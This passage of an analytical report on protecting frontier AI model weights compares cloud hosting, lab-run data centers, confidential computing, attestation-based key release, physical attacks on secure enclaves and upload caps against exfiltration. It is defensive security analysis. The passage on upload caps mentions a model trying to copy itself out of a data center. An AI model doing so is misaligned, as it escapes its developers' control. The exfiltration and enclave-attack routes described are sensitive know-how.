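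AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, blamed a misconfigured firewall that Capital One had installed, along with permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended (his letter appears in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*). Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon was partly responsible and asked the FTC to investigate whether it had failed to protect its services against server-side request forgery, a technique that tricks a server into sending a request on an intruder's behalf (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office). Schmidt accepted that Thompson had probably used this technique but said it was not the main cause.

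Even if the senators were right about Amazon's design, the breach is weak evidence for the first premise. Thompson had left AWS about three years earlier, and anyone with her skills could have run the same scan. Moving to a lab-controlled site wouldn't necessarily prevent an attack like hers, because the lab's engineers could misconfigure a firewall there too. A site with no outside connections would have stopped the scan, but because its network was isolated, regardless of who ran the building.

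### The outsiders who stay

Even a lab that administers every machine itself depends on other companies. It usually has a landlord. Construction crews build the halls, and contractors return to service the cooling and power equipment. Chip and server makers send field engineers to fix faults that the lab's technicians can't. Guards often work for a security firm, and telecom carriers run the lines that leave the site.

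*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes what some of these people could do, mainly in colocation facilities, where several companies rent space in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Short-term local contractors often swap servers there. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device near a company's machines or replace a component with an altered one. Landlords rarely advertise who else rents space on the floor. Shah and Feldman, a former Commerce Department official and a law student who has worked as a government AI engineer, make a plausible case that the opportunity exists, but they don't give an example of anyone stealing weights this way.

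A lab-controlled site can still have other companies in it, depending on what the lab leases. If the lab leases a whole campus, it has no co-tenants and can insist on knowing which contractors come in. If it leases one hall in a shared building, it may have complete control of its own servers while another company rents the hall next door. It could then have more outsiders near its weights than it had in a large provider's own building, where the provider at least decides who enters.

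Construction workers leave before any weights arrive, but a device they hide in a wall or cable tray stays behind. Cooling contractors keep returning, and they may also connect to the building's control systems remotely. Shah and Feldman mention recurring flaws in management and cooling systems that sometimes let one tenant see into or disrupt another's environment. An intruder in the cooling system would still have to cross into the chips' network to reach the weights in their memory. Whether that is possible depends on how the lab has separated the two networks.

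Chip and server makers keep a more direct route. They write firmware that runs on every machine, and the lab has to install their updates or leave known flaws unfixed. A malicious or stolen update could reach all the lab's servers at once without anyone visiting the site. Crowley made a related point when he defended Microsoft's foreign workforce to federal officials. He asked one of them whether only US citizens had written the code in another vendor's product, and the official couldn't be sure. His point is a fair warning for a lab that hopes to run a site on software written only by people it trusts. It is a weak defense of Microsoft's escorts, though, because the engineers in China were sending live commands to working systems, whereas a customer can inspect a finished product before installing it.

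A lab that runs its own site also still has to trust the suppliers of its security equipment. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that industry analysts link the hacking group Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The thieves took secret keys used to generate those codes. A customer that owned its building and employed all its own staff would still have depended on RSA to keep its logins safe.

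Large cloud companies deal with many of the same equipment makers and carriers as a lab would, so moving to a lab-controlled site often leaves this group of trusted outsiders unchanged and may even enlarge it. A cloud company that buys servers by the million can design some of its own hardware, employ a team to examine firmware and press a supplier to fix a flaw. A lab opening its first site will probably buy more finished equipment and ask suppliers for more help with it, at least in the early years.

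Outside repair help creates a small version of the escort problem. According to ProPublica, US government guidelines for maintenance in restricted offices require anyone supervising an uncleared technician to be both cleared and technically qualified. A lab can assign an employee to watch a field engineer replace a faulty switch, but the employee provides little real supervision if they can't tell a normal diagnostic program from a malicious one. The lab can reduce this problem by disconnecting the faulty machine from its network and clearing its memory before the engineer arrives. That works for a single server, but not for a fault that appears only when the whole cluster is running.

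Guards and telecom carriers pose less risk than their access might suggest. A guard who works for a contractor can let someone in, but that person still has to get the weights out of a machine. A carrier can copy all the traffic on its lines, but gains little if the lab encrypts it before it leaves the building. Both are more useful to a thief who already has help inside.

### Who runs the sites that labs have announced

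It can be difficult to tell from outside which layers a lab controls, as Anthropic's program with Fluidstack shows. In its announcement, Anthropic did not say who would own the buildings in Texas and New York, administer the machines or employ the 800 permanent staff. Fluidstack (2025) announced that Anthropic had selected it to deliver the sites, which establishes that it has a role in construction but not what it will do once the sites are built.

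The owners can only be inferred, because Anthropic didn't disclose exact locations (Fortune, 2025). TeraWulf, a company that built data centers for bitcoin mining, had already said it was working with Fluidstack on Google-backed projects in Texas and on the New York shore of Lake Ontario. It declined to comment on whether Anthropic would use them. The partner and states match Anthropic's, so at least some of these are probably the same sites.

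ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026), from the Russian trade press, gives the most specific account of the division of work. It reports that Anthropic gets Google's AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, that TeraWulf and Cipher house the chips, that Fluidstack runs the infrastructure, and that Google provides financial backing. The account is second-hand, and "runs the infrastructure" could mean very different jobs. Fluidstack might only install racks, replace parts and keep the power on, which would confine its staff to the building and repair layers. It might also control the management controllers and the software that allocates machines, in which case it would be in much the same position as the cloud provider that the site was supposed to replace.

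If Anthropic moved a model from Google's cloud to a site filled with Google's chips, Google's data center staff would lose their access to the machines, but Google would still design the chips and presumably supply software needed to run them. Google would have much less access as a supplier, since a supplier can't simply log in, but Anthropic would still have to trust it. A financial guarantor might also have the right to take over a site if its tenant stopped paying, and it is unclear whether Google's agreements include such a right.

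A site's ownership can also change. CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic* reported that TeraWulf agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1 percent stake in a joint venture at Abernathy, Texas, to investors led by Fluidstack. If Anthropic's machines are there, its landlord and its operating partner may become the same company. Anthropic would then have fewer companies to trust, but one company would control both access to the building and the machines, unless Anthropic keeps control of the machines itself.

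TeraWulf's lease with Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, seems closer to the control the argument requires. Anthropic leased the purpose-built campus directly from TeraWulf for 20 years, apparently with no cloud company in between. The campus will have about 401 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and the first part should open in the second half of 2027. A direct lease allows Anthropic to administer the machines itself, but it could still hire Fluidstack or another contractor to do so, and CNA's report doesn't cover the arrangements inside the building. The same uncertainty applies to the Macquarie and GIC sites that Dina described.

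Anthropic appears to be building the ability to run more of its own infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reported that Anthropic had hired Tim Hughes from the data center company Stack Infrastructure and Brett Rogers, who had spent six years building data centers at Google. By June 2026 it had also signed more than a dozen preliminary leases, according to San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Hiring managers who can build and lease sites is a sensible start, but running the layers between the hardware and the lab's programs takes different engineers, and these reports don't show how many of them Anthropic has.

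Meanwhile, Anthropic continues to rent. In September 2026 Insider.gr's *Deal 35 δισ. δολαρίων για Anthropic και Lambda*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported a $35 billion agreement for Anthropic to use computing from the cloud provider Lambda at a Texas site that Hut 8 is developing. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it would spend $45 billion renting from the cloud company Nscale in West Virginia. Unless contracts or technical locks keep their staff out, each deal adds a provider that controls its own machines, and the Texas deal also adds a developer. For any model Anthropic serves at either site, these companies' staff would take the place of the outsiders removed in Kentucky.

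OpenAI's arrangement with Oracle leaves a provider in control of more of the machines. Oracle leased more US data center capacity than any other company in the third quarter of 2025, much of it for OpenAI's work, according to a TD Cowen analysis cited by Fortune. At Abilene, Texas, the best-known of these sites, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings and Oracle supplies the computing to OpenAI. The site is built around OpenAI's needs, but Oracle is still the cloud provider, which makes Abilene a dedicated cluster of the kind that Amazon runs for Anthropic, unless OpenAI has taken over far more of the administration than the arrangement suggests. It is unclear how OpenAI and Oracle divide responsibility for the control plane and the remote management of the servers, and any assessment of the site's security would depend on that division.

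### How much reach passes to a smaller company

A lab that administers its own machines at its own site cuts off the provider's access to the host software, control plane, key storage and everyday support tools. An outsider could use these layers to read decrypted weights remotely, and it was here that the stolen Microsoft key and the escort system exposed customers to strangers. If the lab actually takes over this work, the second premise is largely correct for these layers. It is much weaker for the physical layers, which pass to a landlord and contractors, and it fails for most firmware, because the same suppliers still provide it.

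If a contractor such as Fluidstack administers the machines, most of the access passes from the provider's staff to the contractor's. In the worked example, the 300 staff at the new site pose a total yearly risk of 0.15 percent, whether they work for the lab or for a contractor. The provider's staff had posed a risk of 0.25 percent, so a lab that left all the work to a contractor would remove only 40 percent of the risk from outsiders.

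The new company might still be easier to trust. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own AI businesses, and Habryka's scenario depended on an executive with a reason to want a competitor's model. A company that only builds and runs data centers has less use for a lab's model, although it could sell a stolen copy. It also serves fewer customers, so an intelligence agency that broke into it would reach fewer targets.

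A smaller company has fewer people to divide sensitive work among. A large provider can require one engineer to request a change, a second to approve it and a third to review the log, while a young contractor hurrying to open a site may let one person do all three. Fluidstack ranked third among companies leasing US capacity, ahead of Amazon and Microsoft, in TD Cowen figures that Fortune reported, but that ranking is a poor guide to how carefully it controls its administrators.

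The risk from a contractor depends largely on who holds the passwords to the management controllers and who can change the control plane. If only the lab's own engineers have this access, the contractor can employ many technicians without adding much risk. If the contractor has both kinds of access, the lab has mostly exchanged one provider for another, and it should examine the contractor's staff and systems as closely as it would have examined Amazon's.

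## Locking the operator out of rented machines

A lab that distrusts its provider's administrators can keep renting but insist on machines that give those administrators no way to read the weights. If such machines work as intended, the argument's first premise is false for most of the provider's staff, and the lab gets much of the benefit of its own site without opening one. Amazon already designs its servers to restrict its own employees' access. Chip makers go further, selling processors that isolate data while it is in use and let customers verify that isolation remotely.

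### How Amazon restricts its own administrators

On a conventional rented server, the provider's administrators can log in to the hypervisor and do almost anything. In 2017 AWS introduced a different design, the Nitro System, which all its modern rented machines use. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how it works.

1. AWS keeps management off the processors that customers use. Each server contains separate circuit boards, called Nitro Cards, with their own chips and firmware. The cards handle networking, storage and every command from the control plane, while the customer's programs run on the main board.
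2. When the server starts, the main card checks its own firmware, and AWS withdraws the server from service if anything has changed. A security chip holds the main processors back until the card has also checked the rest of the firmware, including that of the baseboard management controller.
3. The card then loads a very small hypervisor, which has no networking software and no way for anyone to log in.
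4. An employee who needs to maintain the server sends the card a request from a limited list. The card checks that the employee has permission and logs the request. No request on the list returns a customer's data.

The cards also encrypt the customer's stored data, and the unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' own memory. AWS claims that even its most privileged operators can't bypass these restrictions.

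This design removes the remote access that made a provider's engineers more dangerous than its guards. Microsoft's escorts pasted in commands they didn't understand, but a Nitro server gives operators no place to enter such commands. If someone altered the management controller's firmware, it would fail the check at startup. If Amazon's account is accurate, an engineer acting alone has very little chance of reading a model from a running machine's memory.

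### What NCC Group examined and left out

At the end of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan 2023), the French version of the firm's report, assesses seven claims. The first four are that employees can't log in to the host, can't reach customers' content through the management interface, can't read it on the server's own storage or on encrypted volumes, and can't read encrypted traffic on the network. Two more are that the interface always checks identity and permission, and that it always keeps a log. The last is that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

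Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. They also described quotas on how many machines an employee's requests can affect in a given time, so that the damage from a malicious employee would resemble a small hardware failure. One claim depends partly on the customer. AWS still offers unencrypted volumes, and a lab that put its weights on one would lose that protection.

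The reviewers reached these conclusions mostly by interviewing senior Nitro engineers and reading AWS's documents. They didn't test any servers or study the implementation closely, and they said they couldn't confirm that AWS had built what its engineers described. They also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and the software on them, physical security, and any general assessment of the services that control AWS's rented machines.

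Liguori's announcement for AWS, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, presents an outside review as confirmation of the company's claims. The review does confirm them at the level of design, since outside specialists questioned the lead engineer and found no hidden administrator account or emergency bypass in the plans. But it couldn't have caught a programming mistake in the hypervisor, which is probably a more likely way for such a system to fail.

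The exclusion of the control services matters more for Habryka's scenario, because the provider's team would work through the control plane and might never need to log in to a host. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) points out that even if a provider blocks its operators from customers' machines, its control plane may still be able to duplicate those machines or change their configuration, including their security policies.

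NCC Group's assurance also covers only the system it reviewed. Redford and Kuan expressly excluded later policy changes, whether AWS chose them or was forced to make them. Nitro therefore restrains an Amazon employee much better than it restrains Amazon, which writes and signs the firmware and decides what the management interface can do. An executive who wanted a customer's model would have to get altered software through review and signing, so more people would know and more records would exist. That is a considerable obstacle, but the company could still remove it. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), AWS has written the restrictions on its operators into its service terms. A lab could therefore sue over a breach, but suing would not undo the theft of its weights.

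AWS has since supplied better evidence about one component, the part of the hypervisor that controls access to customers' memory. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi reported in 2026 that the company had formally verified it. Formal verification proves mathematically that software behaves as specified for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. According to Wilson, the proof is 330,000 lines long, all checked by machine. It covers the basic operations of starting, running and ending a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The proof answers part of the worry about programming mistakes, but AWS has so far released the component only on machines with its Graviton5 processor, so a lab's AI servers benefit only if they use that processor.

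### Sealed memory and keys that depend on proof

A Nitro customer relies on Amazon's word that the restrictions are in place. Confidential computing is meant to replace some of that reliance with evidence the customer can check. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed part of the machine, the trusted execution environment. The hardware hides this environment's memory even from the operating system and the hypervisor, and turns off the debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing.

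The evidence comes from attestation. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. Any change to the software changes its fingerprint. The chip then signs the fingerprints with a key that only genuine hardware should hold. Anyone who trusts the hardware's maker can check remotely which software is running and whether it is inside a sealed environment.

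In the design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), the lab uses attestation to decide when to release the key to a model.

1. The lab encrypts the weights and leaves them in ordinary storage. It keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. A sealed environment starts on the provider's machine and fetches the encrypted weights. It also creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and puts the public one in its attestation.
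3. The key server checks the signature on the attestation and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the lab has approved.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key. Only the sealed environment has the private key that can open it.
5. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An administrator who copies the stored file cannot read it. If the administrator changes the software, its fingerprint also changes, and the key server does not release the key. The design assumes that a thief controls everything outside the sealed environment, including the provider's network and the rest of the machine, so it does not depend on the administrator's honesty.

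The technique became practical for AI fairly recently. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, early sealed environments had little memory and needed specially written programs, but newer ones can hold an entire virtual machine and run ordinary software.

The weights must also be protected as they pass from the main processor to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own sealed mode and can receive the weights in encrypted form. If an accelerator has no sealed mode, the lab can connect it to the main processor's sealed environment and block everything else from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method is not fully secure because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

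Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company might handle both sorts of accelerator. A small program called a loader is the only software with access to decrypted weights. It runs on its own virtual machine and accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and an internal server has signed. The loader is small enough to check carefully, and engineers can change the much larger body of software around it as often as they like because a mistake there can't expose the weights.

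But in the same post, Anthropic conceded that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data center. So the June 2025 design still required trusting the provider's technicians and the engineers who maintain its hypervisor, though on AWS, Nitro limits what those engineers can do. Anthropic called the work early research, and the post doesn't show how much of the design it has since put into use.

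### Who holds the key

A lab that uses sealed machines can still lose most of their benefit by keeping the decryption key in the wrong place. The easiest choice is the provider's own key service, which can already check attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the provider could then bypass the key-release policy and decrypt the weights itself. Someone who took over the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by making a simple change to that policy.

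If the lab runs its own key server, the provider loses this power, but the lab takes on a difficult engineering task. A mistake in how the server checks signatures could let malicious software pass as approved. The lab also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loader when it finds flaws in them. Otherwise a thief could start a flawed version, pass the server's check, receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

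The strictest option is to create the key inside the sealed environment and never let it out. RAND's 2024 study called for this at SL4 and SL5. It is awkward in practice because some sealed environments have no permanent storage, so a lab might have to keep one running at all times to avoid losing the key.

The lab's choice of key store largely determines how many of the provider's people it must trust. A lab that rents sealed machines but uses the provider's key service could reduce that number by switching to a different key store, which would be much cheaper and faster than opening its own data center.

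### What someone standing at the machine can still do

Even if administrators can't log in, a technician with lasting access to the hardware may still be able to attack it. Encrypted memory makes some physical attacks harder, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the inherent risks of confidential computing, which a lab can't remove by designing its own software well.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, they extracted secrets from sealed environments on recent Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations. They could then forge proof that software was running in a sealed environment. They showed that the problem extended to Nvidia's AI chips, whose sealed mode depends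 partly on the main processor. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these protections to stop physical attacks of this kind.

That answer is a reasonable description of what the companies sell, but it leaves a gap for a lab that wants to exclude a provider's technicians. An attack would be much harder in a working data center than under laboratory conditions. The technician would need special skills and enough time with an opened server, in a building with cameras and colleagues. A state that had recruited the technician could supply the skills and equipment, but it could not provide unobserved time with the server.

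False attestations create a different danger, because a thief can use them without touching the machine that holds the weights. Someone who extracted a signing key from their own server might use it to pass that server off as a sealed machine in the provider's data center, and a key server with weak checks might accept the claim. Attestation alone establishes what a machine is but not where it is, so the lab needs another way to establish its location. To guard against this attack, the lab can release keys only to particular machines it has registered and keep its key server off the public internet.

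There is less evidence about how well Nitro resists physical attacks. Wilson said Nitro's security chip protects against them, but NCC Group had left physical security out of its review. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control over who enters its data centers, which is the usual defense and depends on the provider's guards and choice of staff.

Lockout works best against people who administer machines remotely and worst against people in the building. A lab-controlled site has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, except that the lab can decide who comes near the hardware and watch them. If a lab can get good technical lockout from its provider, the main remaining argument for running its own site is control over physical access.

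### What current AI chips lack

The SL5 draft standard sets out what accelerators would need to do to resist the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that protects the weights even when an attacker controls the server around it, intercepts the data passing between chips, or attacks the chip physically. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt its results before passing them to the rest of the server.

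Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to refuse access by itself, whatever the rest of the server does. Current chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory protection and code checking depend on a sealed environment in the main processor, so an attacker who compromises that environment, as the TEE.fail researchers did, also weakens the accelerator's protection. Thiergart and colleagues also note that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

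Another gap is that a thief might carry data out without breaking any hardware, by combining operations that the chip permits individually. The draft standard mentions two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the main processor and checks the order in which the accelerator does its tasks. The other restricts the accelerator to a few large operations that have been checked in advance, both separately and in combination. A lab could adopt the second remedy without a chip maker's help, though it would have to write its software differently.

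Labs can't expect quick improvement in the hardware. Chip makers have to include these features before they finalize a design, so a lab that wants them in a few years has to ask now. A large cloud company that designs its own chips may get them more easily than a lab that buys from others. For example, Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary behind Nitro, also designs Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

Thiergart and colleagues treat sealed hardware and a sealed site as two layers of the same defense. The draft requires both, so a lab aiming for SL5 has little choice between locking out the operator and running an isolated site. Labs with more modest goals can choose between them.

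### Running a model and training one

RAND's 2024 study reported overwhelming support for confidential computing among the experts it consulted, but concluded that the technology wasn't ready for production use on AI chips. That conclusion is now partly out of date for running finished models. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (May 2025) described a Stanford prototype that joined an H100 in its sealed mode to an AMD processor in a similar mode. The researchers still had to write their own protocol to protect messages sent to the system, because they found no ready-made code. Companies now sell such systems. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a customer's prompts until they reach a server with a valid attestation. Cohere, an AI lab, sells a version of its service that hides prompts and answers from the company operating the machines.

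Cohere's *Security Model* also warns customers that, without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the server's memory. This is the first premise of the argument for lab-controlled data centers, though Cohere sells confidential computing as the remedy.

Most of these products protect customers' prompts, and a lab can't assume that they protect a frontier model's weights equally well. A provider would gain little by stealing one customer's prompts, so protection is good enough if breaking it costs more than those prompts are worth. A frontier model's weights justify a much more expensive attack. However, the same protections can cover both. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay that predicts such systems will eventually become the default, points out that a thief would have to break the protections on users' queries to reach the weights.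 Customers who demand privacy may therefore pay for some of the lab's own security.

RAND has become more confident that models can be run securely under very strict conditions. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could build such centers today from proven technology. Because the centers would need limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that serves millions of customers and updates its models often would find those conditions hard to meet.

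Protection for large training runs is much further behind. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only running a model, not training one. It also leaves out the connections between accelerators, which carry far more sensitive data when thousands of chips jointly update one model. No lab appears to have publicly described training a frontier model entirely inside sealed hardware.

The method also works poorly for training. A program that only loads and runs a finished model can stay small and change rarely, so engineers can check it once and approve its fingerprint. Researchers who train models change their code constantly, and that code has to read and rewrite the weights. Reviewing every change carefully slows research, but if the lab approves changes quickly, the fingerprint confirms only that the machine is running code nobody has examined closely.

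Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a compromise for labs that can't train in a sealed environment. The lab would train on ordinary servers with the strongest conventional protection, then encrypt the finished model and destroy the unencrypted copies. This gives a thief less time to steal readable weights, but the weights would still be readable throughout training. On rented machines, the provider's conventional safeguards would have to protect them for that whole period.

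### Who is left in the circle

Even perfect lockout would leave the lab trusting several parties, though most of them would also be in the circle at a lab-controlled site.

| Party | What it could do | Would the lab's own site remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Leave a hidden flaw, or lose the keys behind attestation | No |
| Firmware signers | Approve altered firmware that opens the sealed memory | Only those who work for the provider |
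| Attestation checker | Vouch for a machine that isn't sealed | Yes, if the lab checks for itself or does without attestation |
| Key server's administrators | Release the key to the wrong machine | No, if they work for the lab |
| Engineers who write and approve the sealed software | Add code that copies the weights | No |

These roles sometimes overlap. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel Trust Authority as the independent service that checks its attestations. Intel is independent of Cohere and of the cloud operator, but when the sealed machine has an Intel processor, Intel is vouching for its own product. AWS designs its Nitro hardware, signs the firmware and runs the buildings. Lockout is more convincing when separate companies do these jobs, because a thief would then have to corrupt more than one.

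A lab and its provider can reduce how much they need to trust whoever builds the sealed software by each building it separately from the same source code and comparing the results. If the copies are identical, neither party secretly added anything during the build, although both could still have missed a flaw in the code.

This technology can also lock out the lab's own staff, which moving to a different data center can't do. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how customers can set up sealed machines that their own administrators can't enter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for the most dangerous models, a lab might keep the weights sealed from the start of training, so that even the lab couldn't read them directly.

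The worked example can be extended to lockout, again with invented rates. Suppose lockout reduces the chance of success for the provider's 200 software staff from 10 percent to 1 percent but has no effect on the 2,300 people who have only physical access. The yearly risk from the provider falls from about 0.25 percent to 0.066 percent, and 70 percent of the remaining risk comes from those 2,300. Adding the lab's 75 employees who work with the weights brings the total to 0.291 percent, compared with 0.375 percent for a lab-controlled site with ordinary hardware.

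That comparison is too favorable to the provider, since a lab can install sealed machines in its own building too. If sealed machines reduce the success rate of the new site's 300 staff from 5 percent to 1 percent, the total there is 0.255 percent. Moving still lowers the total, but by only 0.036 percentage points, about a third of the reduction when neither site had sealed machines.

The 75 employees contribute 0.225 percentage points in both places. If the lab puts them behind the same seal and their success rate falls from 30 percent to 3 percent, the total drops by 0.2 points wherever the machines are, more than five times the reduction from moving. That estimate is optimistic, because some employees study or retrain the model and need closer access than a customer has. But even half that drop would be larger than the reduction from moving.

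Premise 1 is therefore weakest for a finished model that a lab serves from rented machines, provided that the lab controls the key and the provider's administrators are effectively locked out. It is strongest for a model still in training, which those administrators may be able to read. A lab could reasonably train at its own site and serve customers from sealed machines in the cloud. Once it released the model, it would need those sealed machines to keep the benefit of having trained at its own site.

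## Network isolation set by the lab

Someone who reads a model's weights still has to get them out of the data center. Part of premise 3 is that a lab with its own site can make this harder by deciding what the machines connect to. But customers who rent machines already make some of those decisions, so the premise favors a lab-controlled site only if tenants can't apply the most important isolation measures themselves.

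### What a tenant can set

A cloud customer can put its machines on a private network that outsiders can't reach directly, and allow only a short list of connections. It can encrypt the traffic between its machines. It can also encrypt the stored weights and release the key only after attestation, as in Anthropic's design.

Software can also limit the speed of outgoing data. *SNAS* (2026) describes how the data company Snowflake does this for isolated programs on its servers. A small program looks up the speed limit, works out when each packet may leave, and stamps the packet with that time. The operating system holds the packet until then.

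Similar settings would protect a lab well against a hacker who had broken into one of its programs, or against an employee with ordinary permissions. They do less to stop the machines' operator, because someone who administers the host software or the control plane may be able to raise the limit or change the rules. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out the same weakness in firewalls, which filter traffic using rules held in software. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software could rewrite the rules.

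### What requires control of the building

Providers usually manage their servers over a separate network, which connects the control plane to the baseboard management controllers. A tenant can't disconnect this network, because the provider needs it to start and repair the machines. A lab-controlled site needs a management network too, but the lab can run it only as far as a control room in the same building, so nobody can use it from elsewhere.

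Whoever runs the site can also cut its links to the outside world, which creates an air gap. If some data has to cross the gap, the operator can install a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. An optical diode, for example, might have a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other.

If no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken it over. A lab can't go that far, because a model that sends nothing out is useless. A data diode on the outgoing link stops anyone from sending commands back through it but doesn't limit how much data leaves, so the lab also needs to cap the link's speed.

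Data can also leave an isolated computer without a cable. RAND's 2024 study cites experiments in which researchers made such computers send data by radio to a nearby phone, or as sound from an internal speaker. An attacker first has to get malicious software onto the machine, but spies have done that before. Shielded rooms block these signals, but the shielding has to enclose the room completely, so a lab can't order it as an add-on to a rented server.

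| Measure | Shared cloud region | Provider's site built for one lab | Lab-controlled site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private network, filtering, the lab's own encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No management from outside the building | No | If the contract requires it | Yes |
| No links to outside networks | No | If the contract requires it | Yes |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Unlikely | If the contract requires it | Yes |
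| Shielded rooms | Unlikely | If the contract requires it | Yes, if the landlord agrees |

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues combine these measures in two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network on which the lab develops, trains and uses its most sensitive models. It can connect several buildings, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

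The machines that work directly with the weights sit in weight enclaves within this network. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Code runs there only after the lab has tested and signed it, and the AI chips check the signature themselves. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which would be a large change for people used to trying things out on a live model. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the air-gapped network, under looser rules.

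Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the last line of defense, which should hold even if an intruder has got past everything else undetected.

The proposal would also put the whole network, including offices, inside shielded rooms with no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a shielded area would run through hardened pipes with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted.

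Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how low the cap should be, or whether an enclave needs its own building, room or only rack. The second question matters a great deal to the case for lab-controlled sites because, if a shielded rack is enough, a lab might be able to put one in a provider's building, which would be far easier than running its own.

### How a slow link protects a large file

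*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits Greenblatt (2024) with the idea of limiting uploads to prevent the theft of a model. The idea relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the same transfer takes about 93 days.

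A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per parameter (learned number) and repair some of the damage by retraining after the theft. If the lab stores each parameter in 16 bits, this would shrink the file to about a sixteenth of its size.

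| Speed of outgoing link | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time after sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 5 kilobits a second | 51 years | 3.2 years |

A lab would have to lower its upload cap from 1 megabit to 62.5 kilobits a second for a theft with this much compression to still take 93 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nevertheless ranks strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses.

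These times apply only if the thief has the whole link to himself. In practice he shares it with the lab's own traffic, and the lab would notice if that traffic suddenly had less bandwidth. If he can take only a tenth of a 1-megabit link unnoticed, the uncompressed copy takes about two and a half years, and by then the lab may have replaced the model. The cap only delays a theft, so the lab also needs people who watch the link.

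The cap works against any insider because it applies to the link itself. A researcher with full permission to read the weights, a contractor's technician and a hacker with a stolen password all have to send the data through the same device. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The cap would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a distinct kind of insider threat.

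In the worked example, suppose a cap at the new site lowers the success rate of attempts by the lab's 75 employees from 30 percent to 10 percent, as hardened interfaces did. The site's total yearly risk then falls from 0.375 to 0.225 percent, even if the cap has no effect on attempts by other staff. This reduction is larger than the one from moving. Isolation is therefore a separate benefit from reducing the number of trusted parties, and possibly a larger one.

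A cap on outbound data doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the lab still has to control who enters and what they take with them. It also can't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take a fraction of a millisecond to send over a 1-megabit-per-second link, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need nothing else to decrypt it. An algorithmic secret of a few lines would take only slightly longer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* concludes that protecting algorithmic secrets from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and dividing the knowledge among staff.

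Someone also has to install and maintain the cap, and a technician with that access could remove the protection by replacing the device with an ordinary cable. Thiergart and colleagues' rule that two authorized people always be present makes this harder to do alone, and at a lab-controlled site the lab chooses those two people.

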